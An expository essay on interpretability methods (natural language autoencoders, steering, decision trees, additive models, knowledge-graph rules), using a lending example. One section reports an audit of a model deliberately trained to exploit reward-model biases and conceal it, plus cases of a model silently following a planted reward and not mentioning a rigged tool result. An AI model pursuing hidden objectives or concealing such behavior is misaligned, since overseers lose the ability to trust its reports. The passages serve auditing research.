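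RECAP requires developers to choose the facts in advance and train the target to preserve them, so unlike post hoc explanation, it does not work on a finished model. Further training without the classifiers erodes the effect within a few hundred steps. A lender could use RECAP to keep debt and length of residence readable, but it wouldn't help with a factor that nobody had thought to include. The method also doesn't make the target rely on the chosen facts. When Dingeto replaced hidden states that contained them, the target's behavior barely changed.

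## Whether descriptions of hidden states identify the cause of a decision

Even a verbalizer that never made a false claim could leave a lender without the reason for a refusal. The statement "the applicant has high debt" describes what the network represented at one layer and one position. The claim that the network refused because of high debt also implies that it would have granted the loan if the same applicant had had less debt.

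The two toy networks, which differ only in their last steps, show why the truth of the first sentence doesn't determine whether the second is true. Both networks compute the same hidden state (a, b) for the applicant, which is (0.85, 0.55) when debt is 45% of income and (0.40, 0.70) when it is 30%.

| Network | Refuses if | Debt at 45% | Debt at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2a − b is above 1 | 1.15, refusal | 0.10, loan |
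| Altered | a + 3b is below 5 | 2.5, refusal | 2.5, refusal |

High debt caused the refusal only in the original network. But a verbalizer that receives only (0.85, 0.55) gets the same input in both cases, so it can't determine from that input which cause to report. A verbalizer trained for a single network could learn how that network's later layers use debt, but the training of natural language autoencoders doesn't reward this, because the reconstructor stops at the layer the hidden state came from.

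Finding the cause of a decision requires an intervention. Šekrst and Geld's *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* takes its Dallas example from a 2025 experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude Haiku 3.5. A feature associated with Texas became active before the model named Austin as the state capital. When the researchers suppressed this feature and substituted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap would not have changed the answer if the Texas feature had played no part. Such experiments take a lot of work for each prompt, so it would be useful if reading a description could replace them.

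### Steering with an edited description

The best evidence that descriptions have some connection to causes comes from editing them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally follows with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the hidden state at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They tested whether this reflected a plan for the rhyme:

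1. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
2. They ran the reconstructor on the original and edited descriptions and subtracted the first estimate from the second. Call the difference Δ.
3. They added Δ to the model's real hidden state h at the line break, rescaled to a chosen strength α:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

4. They let the model write the second line.

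At a steering strength of 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn a change of wording into a change of hidden state that affects what the model writes. It is weaker evidence that the model had planned its rhyme, because the edited description contained the word "mouse" and, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, Δ may simply have made the model more likely to write about mice. Altering the output by shifting the hidden state strongly in some direction also doesn't show that the model relied on that direction without the intervention.

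Replacing the hidden state is a more precise test. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced Opus 4.6's state at the line break with the reconstruction from the edited description, the rhyme did not change. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, using an autoencoder trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning. The replacement may have failed in Opus 4.6 because the plan has its main effect at a different layer or is spread over several tokens, or because the reconstruction was too inaccurate.

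In a second experiment, the researchers did not put the desired answer into the description. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a line of code in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without that line, it always gave an odd number. The descriptions mentioned a reward for even numbers, and the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty". Steering at a single token with the difference between the original and edited descriptions made odd numbers much more common, and had a larger effect than steering with a random vector.

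This is better evidence, since the word "penalty" doesn't name a number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured a belief that influenced the model's choice. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which Δ carries the content of the edit into the model, and the model responds as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. The experiment would then show that the hidden state affects the choice, but not whether it contains a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers.

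The vector may have only erased the information about the reward, rather than turned it into a penalty. The model gives odd numbers when it has no information about a reward, so either change would have the same effect. A random vector controls for general disruption, but not for this kind of erasure. The share of even numbers also depended on small details of the prompt, and the effect did not seem to occur when the researchers used the public version of the model.

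### Finding a planted objective

Steering tests an explanation that somebody already has, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether descriptions could help an auditor find one. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly common to all reward models, the models that grade a language model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so.

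The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It succeeded if its report established that the target had learned of these biases as a documented phenomenon. Agents that could question the target and read descriptions of its hidden states were able to succeed without access to its training data, which the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. In a typical success, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, then found this labeled in the descriptions as a known bias of reward models.

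Descriptions can therefore reveal a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. But the test concerned what the target knew, so an agent could pass without showing that the target would have left out the chocolate if it had not known about the biases. Descriptions also didn't significantly increase the number of individual biases the agents found. Descriptions from an autoencoder trained at a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models.

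The verbalizer also started as a copy of the target, so it had learned about the fictional study. If the verbalizer supplied the study from its own weights, the description is not evidence that the target used the study when it wrote the recipe.

### Neuron labels that did not predict effects

Researchers had already found a gap between content and cause in labels for single neurons. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the highest-scoring labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. The neurons were active for 64% of the texts that matched their labels, and the labels covered only half of the cases in which the neurons were active. For example, a neuron labeled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

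They then tested whether the model used the neurons as the labels implied. Suppose certain neurons represent the year in "The year after 2023 is". If a researcher overwrites them with their values from "The year after 2000 is", the model should answer 2001. On most tasks of this kind, with numbers the only exception, overwriting the neurons whose labels scored best had about as much effect as overwriting random neurons. Overwriting neurons chosen because their values closely tracked the relevant words had much larger effects, so the test could detect causes where they existed.

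### Predicting the effect of an edit

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues published a similar test for tools that read whole hidden states. The team included developers of both activation oracles and natural language autoencoders. They looked for unexpected behavior in models' responses to prompts taken mostly from real users' conversations, rather than planting a behavior.

One example involved a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, the language model Gemma-3-27B gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when it is really 2 to 11. When an investigating agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and left the rest of the code alone, the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30 responses. The misleading names were therefore a cause of the error.

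The agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, ran about 10 to 15 such experiments for each behavior. Karvonen and colleagues turned the results into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behavior occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the cases in between. The false claims were also plausible, since the agent had chosen to test those edits.

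A second language model, the predictor, then read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also consult one tool up to five times, either an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. It could not edit the prompt or steer the target, because that would have amounted to running the experiment. The table gives the AUROC for telling true claims from false ones across 1,294 claims about Gemma.

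| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's clearly worse. The tools didn't help with a second target, Qwen3-8B, either. Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of tool calls and the number of hidden states per call, and had another model, Claude Fable 5, optimize the prompts and settings overnight, but none of this helped.

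The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behavior, but hardly ever connected them. Karvonen and colleagues examined 479 claims for which the edit did change the behavior. A language model judge found that the descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only three of them (0.6%). The share was still only 1.2% when the judge checked the descriptions of every token in the transcript, instead of only those the predictor had chosen.

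Vaguer clues were more common. The judge found at least one for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. Adding these clues to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUROC by 0.001. The predictor also tended to treat a missing clue as a sign that the edit would have no effect. With the natural language autoencoder, the predictor's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

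In one case, the descriptions improved a prediction about Gemma. Gemma wrongly explained a piece of code, \*&a5, as a trick to prevent compiler optimization, when it was a by-product of the program that had generated the code. The predictor had to estimate the probability that Gemma would give the same explanation if it saw the snippet alone. The descriptions repeated the phrase about compiler optimization and hardly referred to the surrounding code, which suggested a memorized association. With the descriptions, the predictor raised its estimate from 0.25 to 0.72, and Gemma did give the same explanation.

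In another case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video platform Twitch, but the user had not named a streamer. Gemma used "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. Because the descriptions mentioned famous streamers and xqc is one, the predictor answered that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, it had leaned towards the right answer.

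Hidden states may still contain information about causes despite these results. The predictors were much more capable than Gemma and may already have inferred from the transcript most of what anyone could predict. Nobody knows the highest achievable score, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment. Karvonen and colleagues also restricted the benchmark to behaviors with fairly clear causes in the prompt. Even so, a tool that reliably identified causes should have helped here, and no tool did.

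### Whether a hint changed the answer

A narrower problem is to find out whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen3-8B 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When the model chose the marked wrong option, they asked the last question again without the square. The hint had influenced the model if it now answered correctly, and had made no difference if it gave the same wrong answer.

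Bazzani and Mossing collected 438 cases of each kind, matched for difficulty. A language model read a description of the hidden state at the last mark and estimated the probability that the hint had influenced the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a similar set of questions, but they tested only whether the descriptions showed that the marks pointed to correct or incorrect options, which is a fact about the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked instead what the model would have done without the hint.

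Performance improved only during the first 100 rounds of training. Supplying hidden states from more layers and positions, and rewarding factual claims, improved most other scores but not this one. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the hidden states may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise, in which case a better verbalizer would not help.

Two studies with probes suggest that hidden states contain some information about what caused a decision. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a similar test on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. A probe could detect from the hidden state whether a hint had caused the model's answer. The descriptions never mentioned the hint, and monitors that read them could recover little about its effect. Monitors given the output of an activation oracle instead still did worse than the probe.

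*Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, a small audit self-published by Sood, reports the same pattern for two released autoencoders. Sood asked models for their opinion on survey questions, then asked again with some pressure toward one option, such as a statement that most people had chosen it. A simple classifier used the words in the autoencoders' descriptions to predict the model's answer, with an AUROC of 0.992, and the direction of the pressure, with 0.814. It scored only about 0.6 at predicting whether the pressure had changed the answer, where 0.5 is chance.

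Even that figure overstates what the descriptions contributed. A change counted only if the model moved toward the option the pressure favored, so the final answer alone gives some indication of whether the pressure worked.

| Type of pressure | Descriptions | Answer alone | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A described person states a preference | 0.601 | 0.616 | 0.683 |
| A survey found that most people chose the option | 0.577 | 0.579 | 0.859 |

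The descriptions scored much higher on another dataset, from 0.829 to 0.920. But that dataset contained only 32 distinct opinions, which Sood thinks made the outcomes easier to predict.

The probes had an advantage because they were trained on the same question they had to answer. They may also have detected something that only correlates with being influenced, such as uncertainty about the answer. Their success is evidence that the hidden states hold some relevant information, but it doesn't show that the states contain a statement of the cause that a verbalizer could translate.

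Sood also tested whether the autoencoders' training rewarded reports of influence. Adding a true sentence about whether the pressure had changed the answer improved the reconstruction no more than adding a false one, which suggests that the training did not reward such reports.

The audit is also a reason to be cautious about tests that use language models as judges. Sood planted a distinctive word in every description of a run where the pressure had worked and in none of the others. A judge asked to pick the right description from each pair was correct 43% of the time for one autoencoder and 70.5% for the other, although the word alone was enough for a perfect score. Karvonen and colleagues checked their judge by reviewing the statements it had flagged, which would not reveal any it had missed, so the true share of explicit causal statements could be higher than 0.6%. The predictors' scores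 don't depend on that judge, but the predictors could also have missed clues.

### Why the audits succeeded

Descriptions helped to uncover a planted objective but not to explain ordinary behavior, and Karvonen and colleagues offer a plausible reason. Training a model to have one narrow quirk often leaves an out-of-place concept in its hidden states, which an auditor can find by looking for ideas that appear nowhere in the conversation. The cause of naturally occurring behavior is usually in the prompt, and the hidden states represent many features of the prompt whether or not those features affect the output.

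Suppose someone had secretly trained a lender's model to refuse applicants who mentioned a trade union. If the descriptions referred to this rule while the model processed applications that didn't mention a union, that alone would be an important discovery. In an ordinary refusal, the descriptions might mention the applicant's debt, address and employer, which are already on the form, and the lender still wouldn't know which of them had affected the decision.

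The steering experiments fit this account too. The descriptions supplied the content, such as a rabbit or a reward, but the evidence of an effect came from the change in the model's output.

Training on the results of interventions might produce better tools. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change the models' own behavior. On new cases, the models were nearly as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8 was when given only the transcript. But a Llama model trained on results from a Qwen model predicted Qwen's behavior as well as Qwen did, and the reverse was also true. The models seem to have learned general patterns in how a target model responds to edits, and they showed no sign of using their own internal computation.

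### Descriptions as a source of hypotheses

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use descriptions to suggest hypotheses, which they then test by other means. They don't recommend treating the descriptions as proof. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the model switched languages, which led the researchers to look for faulty training data. They found prompts that had been translated into English while their answers were still in the original language. They argue that if they had used a tool that only answers questions, it's hard to imagine what question would have led them to this explanation.

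In another case, Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that instead of the tool's result. A separate method, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this account.

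Karvonen and colleagues question how much the descriptions of hidden states added. They described four behaviors from the autoencoder research to two older Claude models without revealing the causes, and asked for five hypotheses about each. The cause suggested by the hidden-state descriptions was among the first three hypotheses in at least 60% of attempts for every behavior and model, and was often the first. Neither model could have learned these answers from the autoencoder paper, which appeared after their training data ended. But Karvonen and colleagues knew the causes when they described the behaviors, which may have made the causes easier to guess. They expect that a leading model could nearly always produce roughly the right explanation within 10 to 100 guesses, so the harder task is to work out which guess is correct.

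Testing the guesses is cheap when the cause is in the prompt. A full investigation by Karvonen and colleagues cost about $2 in fees for the investigating models, not counting the cost of running the target. Other methods can locate an effect inside the network. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) studied how two models judged personal disputes when the prompt suggested that the author was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered one model's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5%, although its responses often didn't acknowledge the suggestion. The researchers swapped hidden states between runs with and without the suggestion and found that much of its influence passed through the words of the question and through tokens such as line breaks and punctuation. Someone choosing which hidden states to describe could easily overlook the ones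 at line breaks.

Šekrst and Geld object that the advice to verify hypotheses works best where it is least needed. Researchers can test an explanation of a wrong sum, but they have no direct way to confirm that a model in ordinary use has a hidden objective or believes that it is being tested. For the cases in between, they suggest an automated check. A researcher edits a claim in a description and marks the claim as unverified if the reconstruction doesn't change. If it does change, the researcher steers the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and checks whether the output changes as the claim implies. This would expose some unsupported claims, but it has the same weaknesses as the rabbit and reward experiments. A success may only show that the model responds to the content of the edit, and a failure may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong layer.

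Descriptions are most useful as a source of hypotheses when they suggest something nobody would have thought to test. Suppose the descriptions for many refused applicants mention a non-native speaker of English, although the form doesn't ask about language. The lender could rewrite those applications in standard English, without changing any figures, and run the model again. If the model then approved most of them, the new decisions would be good evidence that the wording had caused the refusals.

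## How decision trees tie explanation to prediction, and what this limits

A lender that uses a decision tree can work out, without running the model again, how a different application would have fared. In the loan example, the lender refuses applicants whose debt exceeds 40% of income, then refuses anyone else with under one year at their current address, and lends to the rest. The table shows the paths that the original application and three altered versions take through the tree.

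| Debt | Years at address | Path through the tree | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.5 | debt above 40% | refusal |
| 30% | 0.5 | debt at most 40%, stay under one year | refusal |
| 45% | 2 | debt above 40% | refusal |
| 30% | 2 | debt at most 40%, stay at least one year | loan |

A computer running the tree makes exactly the comparisons listed in the path it follows, so the path accurately describes the computation. A reader can predict the effect of changing an input by checking whether the new value crosses a threshold. Cutting the debt from 90% to 41%, for instance, makes no difference because both figures lead to the same leaf, the end point of a path.

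The tree also makes it easy to find the smallest change that would reverse a refusal. For each leaf that grants a loan, the lender counts how many of the applicant's details would have to change to reach it, then picks the leaf with the lowest count. Here only one leaf grants a loan, and the original applicant would need both a lower debt and a longer stay to reach it. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proves that for trees with yes-or-no inputs, the time this takes grows at most polynomially with the size of the tree. For neural networks the same problem is NP-complete, so no method can solve it quickly for every network unless P equals NP. The paper doesn't claim that computational difficulty is the right measure of whether people can understand a model.

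### Tests that the prediction did not need

The path in the second row of the table has two tests, and the one on debt could mislead a reader into thinking that the low debt contributed to the refusal. An applicant with six months at the address is refused at any level of debt. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) calls a path redundant if it still guarantees the prediction without one of its tests.

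Some redundancy is unavoidable. The lender refuses applicants if their debt is high or their stay is short. Izza and colleagues prove that for any policy of this form with m separate grounds, every tree has a path with m tests, one of which would be enough on its own. If a lender had ten grounds for refusal, some applicants would get a list of nine tests they had passed, followed by the one they had failed.

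They also measured redundancy in trees that two programs had learned from public datasets. On average, 32.1% of the paths were redundant in one program's trees and 46.9% in the other's. In published trees from methods designed to produce small, readable ones, between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant. A path in one of those trees, which classified tic-tac-toe positions, tested five squares when two corners were enough. In a much deeper tree for thyroid data, five or six features could replace a path of 40 tests.

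Izza and colleagues conclude that if interpretability means short explanations, decision trees should not be called interpretable. But a path with redundant tests is still true and still guarantees the prediction, and it can be shortened quickly, in under a third of a second per tree on average. Their procedure drops one test at a time and puts it back if the remaining tests allow a different prediction. No test in the result can be removed, but a different set of tests might be shorter, and finding the shortest is NP-complete even for trees.

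The order of the tests can also be arbitrary. Suppose the lender asked about the address first and the debt second. Every applicant would get the same decision, but the original applicant, who fails both tests, would now get the reason "under one year at current address" instead of "debt exceeds 40% of income". McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, call two such trees predictively equivalent. They counted all the small trees that came close to the best possible score on data about 6,907 people released from prison, used to predict who would be arrested within two years. On average they found about 12,800 trees, which produced only about 2,100 different sets of predictions.

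Their remedy is to rewrite the tree as an unordered formula, such as "refuse if debt exceeds 40% or the stay is under one year". The original applicant can then receive both reasons. The formula also helps when information is missing. Without the debt figure, a clerk following the original tree cannot get past the first question, but the formula shows that a six-month stay is enough for refusal. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025) showed in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* that computing the shortest formula can take exponential time, and they gave polynomial-time methods that answer the same questions directly from the tree.

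### The limits of what a path explains

A path shows that high debt caused the refusal, but like any faithful explanation of a model, it doesn't show that high debt causes people to default. Laub, Pho and Wong (2025) respect this limit in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, where they ask that an interpretable model make clear the cause and effect "within the model". If about 2,100 different sets of predictions fit the data almost equally well, as McTavish and colleagues counted, the particular tree a lender ends up with is also weak evidence about why people default.

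A path also explains only the model it belongs to. Developers sometimes explain an opaque model by training a tree to imitate it, using the original features as inputs and the opaque model's predictions as the correct answers. Such a tree, called a surrogate, is a post hoc explanation even though it looks just like an intrinsically interpretable model.

Take the original toy network, which refuses a loan when its final number is above 1. For an applicant with debt at 42% of income and six months at the address, its hidden state is (0.76, 0.58), and the last step gives

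2 × 0.76 − 0.58 = 0.94.

The network grants the loan, but a surrogate tree with a debt threshold of 40% would predict a refusal, and its path would describe a decision the network never made. If the lender used the tree instead of the network to decide, the same path would correctly explain a real refusal.

### How many leaves a policy needs

If each applicant answers at most d yes-or-no questions, the tree has at most 2^d leaves, because each level of questions at most doubles the number. Two levels allow up to four leaves, and ten allow up to 1,024. Every applicant who reaches a given leaf gets the same prediction.

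Some simple rules require a decision tree to have a leaf for every combination of inputs. Suppose a tree has to decide whether an odd number of ten yes-or-no inputs are "yes". Changing any one input changes the correct answer. If a path skipped an input, two cases that differed only in that input would reach the same leaf, and one would get the wrong answer. Every path therefore has to test all ten inputs, so the tree needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves.

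A neural network can do this with ten hidden units. The first unit outputs 1 if there is at least one "yes", the second if there are at least two, and so on up to ten. The last step alternately adds and subtracts their outputs:

h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − h₄ + … − h₁₀

With three yeses, the first three units output 1 and the rest output 0, so the result is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. With four yeses, the result is 0. The result is 1 exactly when the number of yeses is odd.

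Many lending policies weigh one feature against another, and so does the toy network. As long as both numbers in its hidden state are positive, its final number equals 7 × debt − 4 × years at the address. An applicant with six months at the address can get a loan with debt of up to about 43% of income, and one with a full year can have up to about 71%. On a chart of debt against years, the boundary between loans and refusals is a sloping line. An ordinary decision tree compares one feature at a time with a fixed number, so its boundaries can only be vertical or horizontal, and it has to approximate the slope with a series of steps.

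To see how many steps this takes, rescale both features to run from 0 to 1 and suppose that applicants are spread evenly over the resulting square. The correct policy is to refuse when debt is greater than years, which puts the boundary on the diagonal. The tree divides the years into k equal columns, each 1/k wide, and gives each column one debt threshold, level with the middle of the diagonal's stretch in that column. The threshold is then wrong in two small triangles, one on each side of the middle, whose short sides are both 1/(2k) long. The area of each is

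½ × 1/(2k) × 1/(2k) = 1/(8k²).

With two triangles in each of the k columns, the total share of wrong decisions is

k × 2 × 1/(8k²) = 1/(4k).

The tree needs 25 columns to reduce its error to 1%. Each column has one leaf for loans and one for refusals, so the tree has 50 leaves. Reducing the error to 0.1% takes 500 leaves. A single weighted comparison, "debt minus years is above 0", makes no errors.

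Each path in the 50-leaf tree is still short. Five questions are enough to find the right column, and a sixth compares the debt with that column's threshold. An applicant might learn that the lender refused because years fell between 0.40 and 0.44 on the rescaled chart and debt was above 0.42. This explanation is accurate and easy to check, but it doesn't show that a longer stay makes up for more debt, which someone can see only by comparing the leaves.

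Both limits depend on which features the tree receives. If a developer adds "debt minus years" as a feature, the tree needs only two leaves for the diagonal. But the developer has to know that this combination matters, whereas a neural network can learn it from the data.

### More leaves, more trees and raw pixels

With enough leaves, a tree can separate any two applications that differ in some recorded detail, so the limit on capacity disappears, but the tree becomes harder to read. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites two user studies that linked smaller trees to better understanding. In one, people found trees with fewer leaves more interpretable, and for a given number of leaves they preferred deep trees to shallow ones. A very large tree may also predict badly, because it bases each answer on few records. If a lender has records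 of 10,000 past borrowers, a tree with 50 leaves bases each answer on an average of 200 borrowers, while a tree with 5,000 leaves uses an average of two.

A common alternative is to train hundreds of trees and combine their predictions by averaging or voting, which gives a much finer boundary than one small tree can. But with 500 trees and six questions per path, one refusal can depend on up to 3,000 comparisons. If the applicant's debt falls from 45% to 30%, some trees change their predictions and others don't, so the new result is unknown until all 500 predictions are combined again. A list of the 500 paths would explain the refusal faithfully, but it would be too long for an applicant to use.

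*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model made of simple parts can still be hard to explain. Finding the smallest change that reverses a decision is quick for one tree but NP-complete for a large collection, even if every tree in it is tiny. The search remains manageable with only a few trees, but with linear models it is already hard when two are combined.

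Even a small tree can explain little if its inputs mean nothing to the reader. Suppose a hospital's tree classifies scans by the brightness of individual pixels, and one path tests whether the pixel in row 112, column 87 is brighter than 0.43. That test helped produce the diagnosis, and changing the pixel would have the effect the tree implies. But a doctor wants to know about the shape or density of a growth, and, as Mumuni and Mumuni point out, a single pixel gives no useful information about that. If the image moved sideways by one pixel, it would look the same to the doctor, but every test in the path would apply to a different part of the body.

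### Finding the best small tree

Small trees are less accurate partly because of how developers usually train them, not just because the number of leaves is limited. The standard method is greedy. It starts at the top of the tree with the question that best separates the outcomes, repeats this for each resulting group, and never revises an earlier choice.

Suppose that borrowers default if they are self-employed or have asked for a large loan, but not if both are true, and that all four combinations are equally common. Splitting the borrowers by either employment or loan size leaves half of each group defaulting. Neither split alone improves the predictions, so a greedy method may never make either, even though a tree with four leaves that used both would make no mistakes. Babbar and colleagues prove that on some data, a greedy tree can do little better than guessing while their own method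 is almost perfect.

Methods for optimal sparse trees compare whole trees instead. *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019) gives each tree the score

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves,

where a lower score is better and λ is the price of an extra leaf. If λ is 0.01, a tree with three leaves that misclassifies 12% of cases scores 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15. A tree with five leaves that misclassifies 11% scores 0.16, so the method prefers the smaller tree. An additional leaf has to correct more than 1% of cases to be worth including.

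Learning an optimal tree is NP-hard, and there are far too many possible trees to score one by one. The fastest methods use branch and bound, which rules out large groups of trees at once. If the best tree found so far scores 0.15, and the program can show that no tree starting with a question about age could score below 0.17, it skips all of those trees. The program calculates such limits from facts that hold for every tree. For example, if some past borrowers had identical records but different outcomes, any tree must misclassify the smaller group. The program also saves its results, because asking about debt and then address produces the same groups of borrowers as asking in the opposite order.

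A better search can make a tree much more accurate without adding leaves. *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020) compares three 16-leaf trees for tic-tac-toe positions, each built by a different optimization method. Their accuracies were 82.4%, 86.9% and 90.9%. The least accurate tree wasted some of its leaves by repeating earlier questions.

Speed is the main obstacle to finding optimal trees, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) lists it among the field's open challenges. Babbar and colleagues noticed that greedy choices do the most harm near the top of a tree. Their method, SPLIT, searches thoroughly through the first few levels while assuming greedy choices below them, then improves the lower levels separately. On bicycle rental data, SPLIT took about 10 seconds, compared with about 1,000 for a full search, and its trees were nearly as good. But even an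 optimal tree with 16 leaves can divide applicants into only 16 groups, and it still has to approximate a diagonal boundary with a series of steps.

### Adding up one graph per feature

Additive models handle diagonals much better and remain readable. They score an applicant with a sum in which each feature has its own function:

score = b + f₁(debt) + f₂(years at address) + …

Here b is a constant. In logistic regression each function is a straight line, whereas an additive model can use any shape. In the invented example below, the lender refuses applicants with a score above 0.

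| | Debt 45%, six months | Debt 30%, six months | Debt 42%, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Debt | +0.9 | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| Years at address | +0.4 | +0.4 | −0.7 |
| Score | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Outcome | refusal | loan | loan |

The third applicant gets a loan because ten years at the same address offset a debt of 42%. The two-question tree could not express this policy. The table is also a complete explanation of each decision, because nothing else contributes to the score.

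Explainable boosting machines are additive models that learn their functions from thousands of small trees. Training starts with every function at zero and then goes through the features in turn:

1. Train a very small tree that uses only one feature, such as debt, to predict the errors that the model still makes.
2. Add a small fraction of that tree's output to the function for debt.
3. Do the same for the next feature, and keep cycling through all of them.

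Each tree in this process uses only one feature, so after training the program can add up all the trees for debt and store the result as a single graph of each debt level's contribution. An ordinary collection of trees can't be condensed this way, because its trees mix several features in one path. The machine can also include a few pairs of features, each with a two-way table showing how their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects.

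Laub and colleagues use a small neural network for each feature or pair of features instead of trees. A graph of each network's output shows its full contribution, so nobody needs to understand the weights inside it. Developers can also constrain the graphs. For example, a lender could require that higher debt never improves an applicant's score.

An additive model is easy to read only if it has few graphs and they are reasonably smooth. Features that rise and fall together also cause difficulty, as Mumuni and Mumuni describe for linear models. If people with high debts nearly always have high monthly repayments, training can assign most of the effect to either feature with almost no change in the predictions. The main reason for an applicant's prediction could then differ between two equally accurate models, much as it can between two equivalent trees.

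Additive models also have a limit that trees don't share. Without a table for the pair, no choice of functions can reproduce the rule about self-employment and large loans. Let e₁ and e₀ be the contributions to the score for people who are and aren't self-employed, and l₁ and l₀ those for large and small loans. The two groups that default score e₁ + l₀ and e₀ + l₁, which must both be above the threshold. The two groups that repay score e₁ + l₁ and e₀ + l₀, which must both be at or below it. These requirements contradict each other because both pairs of scores have the same total, e₀ + e₁ + l₀ + l₁. Adding a table for the two features solves the problem, but even a table for every pair of inputs couldn't reproduce the rule about an odd number of yeses among ten inputs.

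## When a knowledge graph determines the answer

Decision trees and additive models work from a fixed list of features for each applicant. Some questions depend on how things are connected, such as whether an applicant's employer belongs to a company that has just failed. A knowledge graph stores these connections as facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, and a program can follow a path of facts to predict a missing one.

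### A rule and its confidence

Suppose a graph contains four facts about an invented woman, Ana, and the cities she has lived in, but not her nationality:

- Ana, born in, Porto
- Porto, city in, Portugal
- Ana, works in, Lyon
- Lyon, city in, France

One rule that could fill the gap is that if a person was born in a city, and the city is in a country, the person has that country's nationality. The rule's confidence is the share of cases meeting its conditions in which the graph also contains the predicted fact. If 100 people in the graph meet the conditions, and the graph lists the matching nationality for 80 of them, then

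confidence = 80/100 = 0.8.

Ana is one of the other 20 because the calculation treats a missing nationality like a different one. If the graph lacks many nationalities, the rule's confidence may be lower than its true accuracy.

*Reinforced Anytime Bottom Up Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Meilicke, Chekol and colleagues, 2020) describes AnyBURL, a program that learns thousands of such rules. It starts from a known fact, such as "Ed speaks Dutch", and walks at random through the graph. It might find that Ed lives in the Netherlands, where Dutch is the official language. It replaces the names with variables to get a general rule, then counts how often the rule holds.

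AnyBURL scores each candidate answer by the highest confidence among the rules that predict it. Suppose a second rule predicts nationality from the country where a person works, with a confidence of 0.55. The table shows how Ana's predicted nationality changes when someone deletes a fact and reapplies the same rules.

| Deleted fact | Score for Portugal | Score for France | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
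| None | 0.8 | 0.55 | Portugal |
| Ana, born in, Porto | none | 0.55 | France |
| Porto, city in, Portugal | none | 0.55 | France |
| Lyon, city in, France | 0.8 | none | Portugal |

The explanation for "Portugal" consists of the birthplace rule and two facts, and deleting either fact removes the prediction. A reader can work this out without running the program, as with a decision tree.

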